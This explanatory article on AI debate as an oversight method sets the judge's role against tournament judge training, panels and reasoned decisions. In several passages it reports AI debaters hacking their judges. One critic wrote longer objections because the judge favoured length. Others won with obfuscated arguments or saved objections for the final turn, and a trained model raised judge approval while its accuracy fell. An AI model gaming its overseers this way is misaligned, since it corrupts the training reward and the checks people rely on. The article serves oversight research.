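# Judge training, panels and reasoned decisions from debating tournaments as tools for AI oversight

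## AI debate and what its judge has to do

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the answer to accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers can use the verdict as a training reward or as a check on work an AI system has already done.

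Debating tournaments also depend on judges who must choose between two well-argued sides. Organisers have long trained these judges, seated them in panels under a chair and expected them to explain their decisions to the debaters. Almost no study has directly tested whether any of these practices would make the judge of an AI debate more reliable, and the answer depends largely on what that judge has to do.

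### Why people need help, and how a verdict becomes training

An AI system can learn some tasks, such as labelling an image, by imitating a person who demonstrates them. There are other tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. In a third group of tasks, the person cannot tell good work from bad, because the work is too long or the flaw too subtle. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this third group to grow as AI systems match or exceed people at more kinds of work. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor "scalable oversight".

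The problem matters because human judgments shape how AI systems behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and choose the ones they prefer. Their time is expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. The system then produces many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes highly scored outputs more likely. Developers can also leave out the people and have a language model do the scoring.

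Either way, the system learns to produce whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. This is usually called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a language model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as a judge to approve or reject its solutions. The share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Debate is an attempt to prevent this by giving the judge an opposing argument before it decides.

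### One debate from question to verdict

Suppose a bug makes an online shop sometimes charge customers twice. An AI coding system has written a 400-line change to fix it, and the shop wants to know whether the change works. The judge can program but has never seen this code. Debater A has to argue that the change fixes the bug, and debater B has to argue that it does not.

A explains that double charges happen when a payment request times out and the shop's software sends it again. The change attaches a reference number to each order, and the payment provider ignores any request with a number it has already received. B replies that the software creates the number when it sends the request, so a repeated request carries a new number and the customer pays twice.

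In the second round, A quotes a line from the checkout page, which creates the number once and passes it along. B grants the point for the checkout page but quotes a different line, where the phone app sends its requests without a number and the software does make a new one each time. A finally argues that the app no longer uses that route. B quotes the app's current settings, which still point to it.

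The judge looks up the lines that B quoted, finds that B described them accurately, and decides with 85% confidence that the change does not fix the bug. If the debate is part of training, B earns the reward. The exact rule varies. Kenton and colleagues had their AI judge vote eight times on the same exchange and rewarded each side with its share of the votes, so a six-to-two split gave 0.75 and 0.25. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges for probabilities, which let them report low confidence when they had learned little from a debate.

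The 2018 design differs from both this example and a tournament in two ways. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, even the same answer, whereas experimenters often assign one side the wrong answer to see whether it can win. They also wanted the judge to let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters lose credit for arguments they leave unanswered, and Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find the difference unintuitive.

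### The premise, and the judge it needs

The judge in the example never read the four hundred lines. Each round narrowed the disagreement until it rested on something the judge could check in a minute. Irving and colleagues worked out how far this narrowing could go in theory by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which takes a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. Alone, the judge can settle only those questions q for which H(q) gives the answer directly. If one system may offer evidence x, the judge can accept a claim whenever some x exists with H(q, x) = 1, which is like checking a proof that one could not have found. With an opponent who may reply with any y, the condition becomes

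∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

meaning that some piece of evidence survives every possible reply. Further rounds add further alternations of "there exists" and "for all". When the number of rounds can grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle every problem in the class PSPACE: everything a computer could solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it took.

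In their example, A states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and B says which. A then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number.

Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy. Unlike the algorithm in the proof, people make mistakes about the small step they finally check. For real debates, Irving and colleagues relied on the empirical premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the shop's case, A's story has to fit all of the code, so B can refute it by finding one line that contradicts it. If the premise holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because any lie gives the opponent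 a winning reply.

Whether it holds depends on the judge, because the verdict determines the debaters' reward and the rules have no other way to favor the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. In the example of the shop's bug, a judge already convinced that reference numbers always prevent double charges might have dismissed B's objection, and training would then have rewarded A for a wrong answer.

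Irving and colleagues worried about this tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The remedies they suggested included taking a majority vote of several judges, finding out which people judge best and giving them more weight, and teaching people to judge better. Tournaments already do versions of all three, but AI researchers have been slow to try them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still calls experiments on whether human judges are good enough a key need. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), whose own experiments included panels, write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that existing debate experiments had relied on a single judge.

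### When debate helps a judge

Experimenters test a judge's accuracy with known-answer questions, whose correct answers they already have. For the shop's bug, they could get the answer by forcing a timeout in the phone app and counting the charges. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Some researchers use a gentler form, open consultancy, which lets the AI defend its own answer.

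Debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could tell the judge something useful and the judge could check it. In earlier experiments with reading-comprehension questions, debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could see the passage, but much of the advantage disappeared when the judge could see it too. Carro and colleagues hid nothing from the judges and found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. Results for AI judges were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most specific account of when it is worth debating an answer the judge can see: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

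Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers checked these verdicts against software tests and hidden answers. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two.

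In the two pairs without a gain, the critic classified solutions no better than the unaided judge. The judges also did less checking of their own. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of these judges and found that it had verified the solution itself in 67–82% of those from consultancies, but in only 16–31% of those from debates, where it instead summarised the critic's objection as testimony. In the three successful pairs, the judges kept checking and wrongly approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals.

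Elasky and colleagues base their condition on only five pairs and treat it as a well-supported hypothesis. All of their judges were AI models, and a program could verify the answers to their tasks. Still, the finding about verification gives anyone who trains judges a specific goal.

### Winning while wrong

A debater can defeat even a diligent judge with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate in practice. Suppose A had defended the code change with two hundred steps of reasoning about the order in which the shop's servers handle messages. B may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step fails. If the judge accepts any argument that hasn't been refuted, A wins. OpenAI researchers ran into this problem in 2019 in debates between people. It directly contradicts the 2018 premise that telling a lie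 is harder than refuting one.

A debater hacks a judge by exploiting the judge's errors or biases to win approval, regardless of the truth. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the AI judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 150 words fixed this, though it sometimes kept the critic from explaining a real flaw properly. With the limit, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues still think that hacking is probably the default result when nothing restrains the debaters.

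### Three jobs for a judge

How much a judge's mistake matters depends on how the verdict is used. A judge may label training data, audit someone else's verdicts, or decide a single high-stakes case.

Labelling takes a huge number of verdicts, so Irving and colleagues, who expected human time to run short, proposed training a model on human verdicts to judge most debates. Training can still work when a labeller makes many random errors. If one verdict in five is wrong and the errors follow no pattern, the right answer still wins 80% of the time and training still favours it. A labeller who errs only once in twenty, but does so whenever a debater cites a line of code that does not exist, is more dangerous. Training will reward the false citation, so debaters will use it more often and the error rate will rise. Elasky and colleagues also point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the system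 that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

An auditor judges a sample of the same debates again and compares the results. Irving and colleagues suggested showing a debate both to a person and to the model that predicts that person's verdicts. Because the sample is small, the auditor can spend an hour on a debate that the labeller judged in seconds. Auditors are useful so far as their mistakes differ from the labeller's. If both are swayed by long critiques, their verdicts will agree closely and the auditor will miss the problem. Rare failures are hard to catch even without a shared weakness. If debaters have hacked one verdict in a thousand, a random sample of 200 will contain no hacked verdicts about 82% of the time.

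Deciding a single case is closer to how people already use AI at work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a system in use is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is the structure of consultancy. The shop's manager is in that position before putting the code change into the live payment system, and could ask for a debate first. No later verdicts will average out a mistake, so a judge who is wrong one time in five leaves the shop with a one-in-five risk of a wrong decision, whether or not the errors follow a pattern. But the manager has time to consult several judges, ask for their reasons and demand more evidence. A judge's doubt is also more useful here than in training. If the judge is only 55% confident that the change works, the manager can keep it out of the live system until someone has tested it, whereas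 a training run might just turn that 55% into a reward of 0.55.

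## How debating tournaments train judges, run panels and explain decisions

The shop's manager could ask several people to judge the debate over the code change and explain their verdicts. Debating tournaments do this in every round, and the organisers of two large student championships have written down how they do it. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), each debate has four teams of two speakers, and the judges rank the teams from first to fourth. At the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), two national teams of secondary-school students debate and the judges pick a winner.

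Senior university judges compiled the first edition of WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* for the 2015 championship in Malaysia. They wrote that judges without a shared text relied on personal intuition and local habits. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021, and the judges in charge of the 2026 championship in Sofia updated it again, so current time limits and scoring rules may differ from those of 2015. The basic sequence was still the same when the World Schools organisers compared the two procedures in WSDC's *Judge Training* (2023).

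### Who is in charge

The adjudication core, a small group of senior judges, is responsible for the judging. They set the motions (the statements for debate), train and grade the other judges, and assign them to rooms. For the universities championship that opens in Ottawa on 27 December 2026, WUDC lists a core of three co-chief adjudicators and six other members. One of the six, Udai Kamath, won the 2026 championship as a debater. A separate team of six keeps the running results, which determine who reaches the knock-out rounds.

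At the schools championship, the chief adjudicators choose a senior panel to help them. Under WSDC's *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), the host nominates one or two chief adjudicators, and a committee of the member nations approves them. Each must have judged at a previous championship or coached at two, and at least one must have served on the senior panel before. Between three and nine months before the first debate, the chief adjudicators pick the rest of the panel from judges who apply. As far as possible, the panel must match the geographic, linguistic, gender and cultural mix of the judges who will attend, and at least one member must not be a native English speaker. Other panel members can advise, but only the chief adjudicators can formally assign a judge to a debate or bar one from judging.

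### Briefing and testing the judges

The schools championship needs many judges at once, so each competing nation must normally send at least one qualified judge or pay the equivalent of a judge's registration fee. To qualify, judges need a nomination from their home nation and two years of regular experience with top-level school or university debates. The chief adjudicators can also admit people who have judged at an earlier championship or whom they consider experienced enough.

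These judges arrive with different habits. In *Notes for Adjudicators*, Erskine, Dixon and colleagues (1995) told them to leave their national rule books and mark sheets in their suitcases. World Schools had adopted a common mark sheet only in 1993, and some judges were still commenting on whether speakers held small cards or stood in front of the lectern. This happened on one occasion at a grand final.

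Organisers now run courses for judges before the championship. WSDC's *Judge Academy* (2024) covers the format, the speakers' roles, the judging process and scoring. WSDC (2021) offered separate beginner and intermediate sessions. According to WUDC's *Training Resources*, Klaudia Maciejewska and Hadar Goldberg created a five-module programme for the 2021 universities championship in Korea, aimed at judges new to the four-team format. Discover Korea put the course online, counted completed exercises towards a certificate and invited volunteers to join recorded panels with an experienced chair.

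Some tournaments also hold a calibration round to check whether judges apply the same standards. Typically, every judge watches the same debate, often on video, and writes down a ranking, speaker scores and a short justification without consulting anyone. The adjudication core compares each judge's answers with a reference verdict it agreed on beforehand, then explains its reasoning so that judges can see where theirs differed.

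A ranking of four teams contains six pairs, so the core can measure how far a judge disagrees with the reference ranking by counting the pairs the judge orders differently. If the reference order is A, B, C, D, a judge who swaps the top two teams agrees with it on five of the six pairs, while a judge who puts D first and leaves the others in order agrees on three. Scores can also reveal that a judge who ranks teams well may be marking too generously, for example if the judge gives a speech 82 and the core gives it 75.

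The reference verdict is an expert opinion, so a calibration round can show that a judge disagrees with the core but not which of them is right. A question with a known answer can show whether the judge is right.

WSDC's chief adjudicators may assess a judge at any time before or during the championship, and the rules do not prescribe a particular test. They must consider whether the judge can give sufficient reasons for a decision, has seriously misapplied the rules, has made remarks that cast doubt on the judge's competence or impartiality, or is affected by tiredness, illness or drink. The chief adjudicators can bar a judge from further debates, but must first consider whether counselling would solve the problem.

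### Grades and rooms

The adjudication core grades judges by their experience, any test results and feedback during the tournament. The chair leads a panel and votes alongside the panellists. Trainees take notes, rank the teams and join the discussion, but they don't vote. WUDC treats the trainee grade as temporary, and most trainees become panellists or chairs after one or two rounds, especially if the other judges speak well of them. The grade often means only that a judge has little experience or that the core knows little about them.

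Fifteen minutes before the speeches start, the core announces the motion and the draw, which shows who will debate whom and in which room. The core tries to have the best judges chair the panels. At the schools championship, every panel has an odd number of judges, and at least three. Judges may not hear their own nation's team, or any team about which a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, and they must declare any relationship with a participant that might cast doubt on it. Nobody may both coach and judge at the same championship. Judges also may not hear the same team a disproportionate number of times.

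If a judge on a three-judge World Schools panel falls ill during a debate, the other two carry on. If they disagree, the more senior judge has the casting vote. The chief adjudicator must decide which judge is senior before either hands in a ballot, so nobody can settle the result by making that choice after seeing the votes.

### From notes to an initial call

Judges take notes throughout the speeches. The template in WSDC's 2023 training has separate spaces for the speaker's arguments, the judge's comments on them, and points of information (short interjections that opponents may offer during a speech) with the speaker's replies. The judge also notes a tentative score. Separating the arguments from the comments helps later, when two judges remember a speech differently.

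After the debate, the debaters leave and each judge goes through these notes alone. WSDC (2020) instructs the judge to identify the questions that decided the debate, determine which team won each of them, and weigh the questions against one another. On a motion to ban alcohol, the questions might be whether drinking is a legitimate choice and whether a ban would reduce harm to drinkers and their families. If each team won one, the judge decides which matters more, looking first at what the teams agreed was important and then at the reasons they gave. Judges supply their own weighing only if the teams offered none.

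The verdict a judge reaches at this point is called the initial call. WUDC expects judges to have some opinion as soon as the debate ends, though they may take a couple of minutes to organise their notes. A panellist can offer a full ranking or just a few comparisons, such as that opening government beat closing government, and should mention any doubts. The call is provisional, and judges are not penalised for changing it.

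World Schools judges have more often had to commit to a decision before discussing the debate. Under the 2025 rules, they sit apart so that they cannot see each other's mark sheets, and they hand the sheets in before they confer. They then confer to brief the judge who will explain the result. Abril's *Adjudicators' Training Material* gives World Schools judges five minutes to decide and five to ten minutes to discuss, and does not let them change their decision once discussion has begun. In 2023, however, the trainers had panels discuss the debate first. Each judge then reconsidered their preliminary verdict and filled in a ballot alone.

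World Schools results show when judges disagreed. A team can win by two votes to one, and the organisers count judges' votes to separate teams with the same number of wins. A university panel submits a single ballot with the final ranking and scores, so unless the judges keep their notes, nobody can tell afterwards how each of them first ranked the teams or who changed their mind.

### Discussion and voting

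The chair begins by asking the panellists for their calls. Three judges who each rank four teams can produce 13,824 combinations of initial calls. WUDC groups the common ones into four situations and advises the chair on each.

If everyone agrees, the panel should still talk briefly, to check that the judges have similar reasons and have considered all four teams. If one judge disagrees with the rest, the chair asks that judge to defend the minority position and limits the discussion to the teams in dispute. The others should not assume that this judge is wrong. When the rankings partly overlap, the chair confirms the shared parts and spends the discussion on the rest. When the rankings have nothing in common, which WUDC labels "Chaos", the chair takes the panel through each team's arguments or through the clashes between pairs of teams. The result of such debates often depends on one argument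 that the judges understood differently. After a short discussion, everyone ranks the teams again.

The panel has 15 minutes for all of this, including the scores, so the chair should consider a vote after about 12. The adjudication core may allow another five or ten minutes if the tournament is running on time. In a vote, the judges settle each ranking they still dispute by majority. The chair's vote counts the same as anyone else's, except that the chair's side wins if an even-numbered panel ties.

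WUDC asks panels to aim for consensus, but judges who remain unpersuaded should stick to their view. They should not trade concessions, for instance by letting one judge choose the winner and another the runner-up, because the panel could not coherently justify the resulting ranking.

The panel gives speaker scores last, after ranking the teams. WUDC's scale runs from 50 to 100, with 75 for an average speech. Teams get three points for finishing first, two for second, one for third and none for fourth. Many end the preliminary rounds level on points, and the organisers then use speaker scores to decide which of them go through. Within a debate, the scores have to follow the ranking, and each team's combined score must be at least one point above that of the team below it. The gaps should reflect the majority's view, so a panel cannot make a clear result look close to console an outvoted judge.

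World Schools judges score separately, giving each main speech between 60 and 80 points, but they too must give the winning team the higher total. Under both WSDC's 2020 training and the National Speech & Debate Association's *Judges Briefing*, used in the United States, a judge who has given the losing team the higher total must revise the scores. The margin therefore shows how close the judge thought the debate was, but it is not a separate check on who won or the probability that the verdict is right.

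### A panel whose calls differ

Suppose the motion is that large cities should make public transport free. Opening government argues that free travel would get people out of their cars. Opening opposition replies that the city would lose fare revenue and have to run fewer buses, and that most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked. Opening government's second speaker answers that a charge on drivers could replace that revenue. Opening opposition never responds to this.

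Closing government has to add something new, so it argues that fines for travelling without a ticket push poor passengers into debt. Closing opposition replies that most large cities already give poor passengers free or cheap passes. It also explains that drivers would stay in their cars because buses are slow and infrequent, which free tickets wouldn't change. Closing government's last speaker repeats the argument about fines without mentioning the passes.

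Ruth chairs the panel, and Daniel and Mei are the panellists. Their initial calls appear below, together with Mei's revised call and the result.

| Place | Ruth (chair) | Daniel | Mei, at first | Mei, after discussion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opening opposition | Closing opposition | Closing government | Closing opposition | Closing opposition |
| Second | Closing opposition | Opening opposition | Opening opposition | Opening opposition | Opening opposition |
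| Third | Closing government | Closing government | Closing opposition | Closing government | Closing government |
| Fourth | Opening government | Opening government | Opening government | Opening government | Opening government |

All three put opening government last, so Ruth confirms that and turns to the other places. She asks Mei why closing government should win. Mei answers that nobody dealt with the fines, and that closing opposition mostly repeated opening opposition's arguments.

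Ruth and Daniel both have the reply about passes in their notes, and Daniel also reads out the explanation of why drivers would stay in their cars. Mei realises she was still writing up the previous speech at that point. With the passes taken into account, she thinks the argument about fines is much weaker. She also accepts that closing opposition contributed something of its own, and moves it from third to first. Closing government drops from first to third, behind opening opposition, whose point about people who would have walked concerned the policy's main purpose and was never answered.

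Ruth, now in the minority, thinks opening opposition had already established that free travel would attract the wrong passengers, and that closing opposition only filled in the details. Daniel and Mei think opening opposition asserted this and closing opposition gave the reason. After 12 minutes no one has changed their mind, so they vote, and closing opposition wins two to one.

A vote on the initial calls would have produced a different winner. Ruth and Mei both had opening opposition ahead of closing opposition, and the vote on every other pair of teams would also have matched Ruth's ranking. The discussion changed the result because it filled a gap in one judge's notes. It could instead have led the panel to a wrong result if Ruth and Daniel had misremembered the speech and Mei had believed them.

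The panel scores the speakers in its last three minutes. Closing opposition's speakers get 79 and 78, a total of 157, and opening opposition's get 80 and 75, for 155. Closing government gets 151 and opening government 147. Team totals must follow the ranking, but the best individual speaker can be on the team that came second.

### What the debaters hear

The chair normally delivers the oral adjudication. At WUDC, an outvoted chair hands over at least the disputed part to a panellist from the majority, so Ruth asks Daniel to speak.

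He announces the ranking and then compares the teams in pairs. He explains that closing opposition beat opening opposition because it showed why drivers would not switch, while opening opposition claimed that free travel would attract people who now walk. Opening government's proposed charge on drivers, which went unanswered, weakened opening opposition's other argument, about lost fares. Closing government's argument about fines was new and important, but the existing passes answered much of it, so the team came third. Opening government came last because its case depended on drivers giving up their cars, and both opposition teams had weakened that claim.

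All of these reasons refer to what happened in the debate. Daniel may also suggest that opening opposition could have asked how much a charge on drivers would raise. WUDC wants judges to keep such advice separate from the reasons for the decision, because an argument that nobody made cannot explain the result. WSDC's 2020 trainers give a typical example of the mistake, in which a judge penalises a team for leaving out the economy because the judge personally thinks it relevant.

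WUDC also warns against comments that sound like reasons but don't identify any. Telling the winners that they "really brought the case home" doesn't explain to the other teams what the winners did. A complaint that a speaker put the arguments in the wrong order or stopped after five minutes is about form, which matters only if it made the arguments less persuasive. Judges also shouldn't treat any offence as automatically putting a team last. A speaker who refuses every point of information has engaged less with the other side, but the judges still have to consider the rest of the speech.

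Some judges decide quickly and then look for reasons to justify the result. WUDC considers this especially likely when the whole panel agrees, because the judges may take their agreement as proof that they are right. It tells them to review what all four teams contributed and to base the result on their reasons. The debaters are outside during the discussion, so they cannot tell whether the panel did this.

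At the schools championship, Abril limits the reason for decision to five or six minutes and has the judge name the winner first, because suspense distracts people from the explanation. If the panel split, the 2023 trainers wanted the judge giving the decision to report the dissenting views as well. Debaters can also ask all the judges for individual advice.

The last few preliminary rounds of the universities championship are closed, meaning teams don't learn the result or the judges' reasons until the organisers have announced who has reached the knock-out rounds.

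### How judges reach the final rounds

At WUDC, teams rate whoever delivered the adjudication, chairs rate their panellists, and panellists rate their chair. In the example, the four teams would rate Daniel, Ruth would rate Daniel and Mei, and Daniel and Mei would rate Ruth. The adjudication core uses the ratings to decide which trainees should get a vote, who should chair and who should judge the most important debates.

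The raters have seen different things. Ruth knows that Mei missed part of a speech and changed her mind when she heard what was in it. The teams know only how well Daniel explained the result, and three of them have just learned that they didn't win. WUDC warns debaters that they cannot reliably judge a debate in which they took part. They spend much of it conferring and writing their own speeches, and they know what they meant to argue, whereas judges know only what they heard. Because nobody has an answer key, judges can earn high ratings by listening well and explaining clearly without anyone finding out how often their verdicts were right.

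World Schools judges have to give each other feedback, which Abril collects through an online form. The chief adjudicators' panel later announces the "judge break", the list of judges it has chosen for the knock-out rounds. The panel rewards strong performance but also tries to keep a representative mix of judges. Some of the chosen judges never judge a knock-out debate, because they have a conflict of interest or their own nation is still competing.

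Coaches, team managers and fellow judges can also complain in writing within 24 hours of a debate. The chief adjudicators must investigate and talk to the judge before upholding a complaint. They can then counsel the judge, order more training, have the judge sit in as a shadow, or stand the judge down. They also notify the chief adjudicators of the next championship. But WSDC never overturns a result, so a successful complaint can improve later judging without helping the team harmed by the mistake.

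### Single judges and written ballots in the United States

Some American tournaments use the World Schools format, but in many other formats a single judge decides each preliminary debate, and panels appear only in the knock-out rounds. A judge like Mei, deciding a preliminary debate alone, would have nobody to point out the gap in her notes.

Debaters therefore care a lot about who their judge will be. WDCA (2026), which runs a state tournament, posts judges' assignments with each round's pairings and publishes a list of standby judges. On many circuits, judges publish a "paradigm", a statement of how they decide debates, which kinds of argument they favour and how fast a speaker they can follow. Some tournaments use mutual preference judging, in which teams rank the available judges and the tournament tries to assign one whom both sides ranked highly.

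A published paradigm makes a judge more predictable but also lets debaters tailor their arguments to that judge's tastes. WUDC and WSDC ask all their judges to apply a common standard, so the result should depend less on who is judging. An AI debater trained against a single judge could learn that judge's tastes from the rewards, even without a paradigm.

American judges also often write down their reason for decision, whether or not they explain it aloud. Under the Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge Handbook* (2026), judges score debaters with a rubric and submit only written evaluations. Debaters can't question the judge on the spot, as they could after an oral adjudication, but others can later read the evaluation and compare it with a recording of the debate.

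## Three views on what AI oversight should take from tournament judging

Debaters and AI researchers disagree about how much tournament judging practices would help the judge of an AI debate. Some former debaters want to borrow them because tournament organisers have spent decades closing loopholes that AI debaters are now finding. Others, including some who now work on AI debate, think the history of debating is more useful as a warning about what debaters do to their judges. The UK government's AI Security Institute starts from psychology, and would measure how well people judge before working out how to combine their judgments. There have been few direct tests, so all three groups argue mainly from theory and analogy.

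### Borrowing the practices

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that judges should be studied as seriously as debaters. They expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it. Debaters can win by pointing out a bias if the judge will then drop it, or by confirming the bias if the judge enjoys hearing it confirmed. Debate might therefore work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. They called this only an intuition and warned that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. But if people are anywhere near the threshold, a modest improvement in judging could matter a great deal.

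Irving and Askell drew their hope of improving judges from research on forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals did, and kept doing so for years. These "superforecasters" owed their accuracy to particular habits of thought, improved with practice and did better still in teams. Even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate a year or two later. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

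Several of the methods Irving and Askell wanted to test are familiar from tournaments. One way to pick out good judges would be to compare their verdicts with those of experts, much as an adjudication core does in a calibration round. Possible training methods include practice, peer review, expert panels and tournaments. They could not rule out that training a very capable system would take millions of short judgments from thousands of people, in which case the best judges might have to supervise the others. When asked at a 2018 talk how to keep trolls out of such a project, Askell said she wanted a vetted, trained pool of judges, because extra data from badly biased people might not help at all.

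Irving and Askell treat all of this as something to test by experiment. Some former policy debaters go further and recommend particular rules. In policy debate, an American format, two teams of two argue for and against a plan. Each speaker gives a long "constructive" speech to set out arguments, and later a shorter "rebuttal".

The rule they most want to copy concerns late arguments. In one AI debate format, a model proposes an answer, another model criticises it and a judge decides. Critics trained this way have learned to save their best objection for the final turn, when nobody can answer it. In the debate about the shop's code, B could have waited until the end to mention the phone app. A might have had a good reply, but the judge would never have heard it. This tactic would work just as well if B had made up the flaw.

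Policy debaters may introduce new arguments only in the constructive speeches. In the rebuttals they can develop what the teams have already argued, and judges should ignore any new arguments. Under this rule, B would have to mention the phone app early. It could still quote the app's current settings in its last turn, because that answers A's claim that the app no longer uses the old route.

The side defending the plan also speaks first and last, which makes up for its burden of proving the case. This order gives the opposing team two speeches in a row. In high-school debates those speeches total thirteen minutes, and the next speaker has five minutes to answer them.

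Policy debaters also question each other for three minutes after every constructive speech, so they can expose a bad citation or pin down a vague claim. They argue both sides of the topic over a tournament, and developers could likewise rerun a debate with the two models' sides swapped. If the same model wins both times, the judge is probably rewarding skill.

Supporters of borrowing from tournament debating admit that policy debate is an artificial game in which people defend absurd plans. They still think that a loophole is a reason to refine the rules, and that starting again with a simpler format would throw away what organisers have learned.

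### Studying how judging goes wrong

Other former debaters look at the same history and notice how the competitors changed. Over a few seasons, students try different ways of arguing and keep those that win, as an AI debater does in training. Speakers in parliamentary debating now announce "structural reasons" for claims that have none, because judges reward the phrase. Similarly, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to write long objections because its judge favored them.

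Fast speaking is the best-documented case. The 3NR (2020), a debate blog, traces complaints about it to a 1918 article by Chas F. Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota. *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* (1996), by the coach Bill Southworth, reports that debaters at the National Debate Tournament, a championship for American college teams, were already speaking at over 200 words a minute in 1949. By 1990 they spoke at 318 words a minute and read out seven times as many quotations.

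Southworth's account also suggests how this happened. In 1948 three leading coaches listed the worst faults of debaters. One put assertions without proof at the top, and the others complained of poor research and of conclusions drawn from too little evidence. But the two teams in the 1969 final read 62 quotations between them, and the teams in the 1984 final read 192. When Southworth was a student, judges never read the quoted evidence for themselves after a debate, but by 1975 virtually all of them did. Debaters saw that evidence now counted for more, and when tournaments let them state preferences among judges, they favoured the ones who read it.

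The judges were rewarding something sensible, and it cured the old fault, but it also encouraged speeches that few outsiders could follow. Southworth thought the 1948 coaches would have admired the research but been less happy with the speaking.

Serious debaters' convention of treating an unanswered argument as conceded, however bad it is, pushed in the same direction. The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020) reprints a description of it from a novel by Ben Lerner, a former national champion. Under this convention, a team can win by making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer, a tactic known as spreading. Judges could have stopped this but mostly didn't. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes, or, What Is Wrong with Speed Debate*, Modde wrote that he was ashamed of having helped it along by not making students speak clearly.

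These figures show that debaters adapted to their judges over four decades, and that judges adapted in turn. They don't show that verdicts became less accurate, since there was no answer key to check them against and experienced judges could follow speeches that baffled a visitor. A training run could go through as many debates in far less time, with no outsider present to object that the speeches had become hard to follow.

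### Slower formats and lay judges

Organisers responded to the complaints more than once. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Centennial Timeline* dates the first national Lincoln-Douglas debates to 1979. In this format, one student debates another on a question of values. Its founders wanted a slower alternative to policy debate that an ordinary adult could follow and even judge.

For some years they had one. Then, in 2000, the coach William McCrady described in *Speed in L/D* a student who delivered her case at what he guessed was over 200 words a minute. Her opponent spoke at a normal pace, tried to answer everything and lost. McCrady respected judges who could follow such speeches. He was more troubled by judges who couldn't, but still gave the speaker credit for putting her opponent at a disadvantage. Steve Davis, the 1999 champion, recalled in Rostrum's *Lincoln Douglas Debate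 Turns 30* that as a student he had marvelled at how slowly the finalists of five years earlier spoke. He could barely understand a competitor he saw from 2009.

By the early 2000s, critics within Lincoln-Douglas debate blamed judging for the spread of jargon and arguments about debating itself. Coaches were hiring recent debaters to judge in their place, and these judges liked the style they had grown up with. Some large tournaments had also adopted mutual preference judging, which let teams strike judges they didn't want, so a judge who objected to the new style could end up with no debates to judge. Defenders could reply that every skilled activity, such as gymnastics, relies on its own experts. But the critics saw debate as a way of teaching people to argue outside tournaments, and thought any open-minded adult could tell whether it was working.

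The national association tried again with Ted Turner Debate, now called Public Forum, whose stated purpose was "Promoting audience and media centered debate" (quoted in Durkee, 2003). Donus Roberts, an award-winning coach, welcomed it because the older events had filled up with code-words and speeches that ordinary people couldn't understand. Peters (2003) was dismayed that he dismissed the association's other events. Within two decades, according to The 3NR, many Public Forum debates were as fast as policy debates, and attempts to slow debaters down had "largely failed".

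Some organisers changed the judges as well. The constitution of the International Public Debate Association, which UU Debate reproduces, encourages tournaments to use as many "real-world judges" as possible and to keep their training minimal. Monash Debaters' *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* notes that even experts who judge four-team debates at university tournaments should try to decide as an intelligent ordinary person would.

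The reply that debating corrects itself is partly right. People noticed the drift and acted, but competition wore down two of their new formats. Lay judging is also an awkward example for advocates of judge training, since its supporters want judges to have less training. It removes the reward for speaking too fast for a newcomer to follow, but it may reward charm, and a newcomer who can't read code would be of little use to the shop.

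### Cases too large to state

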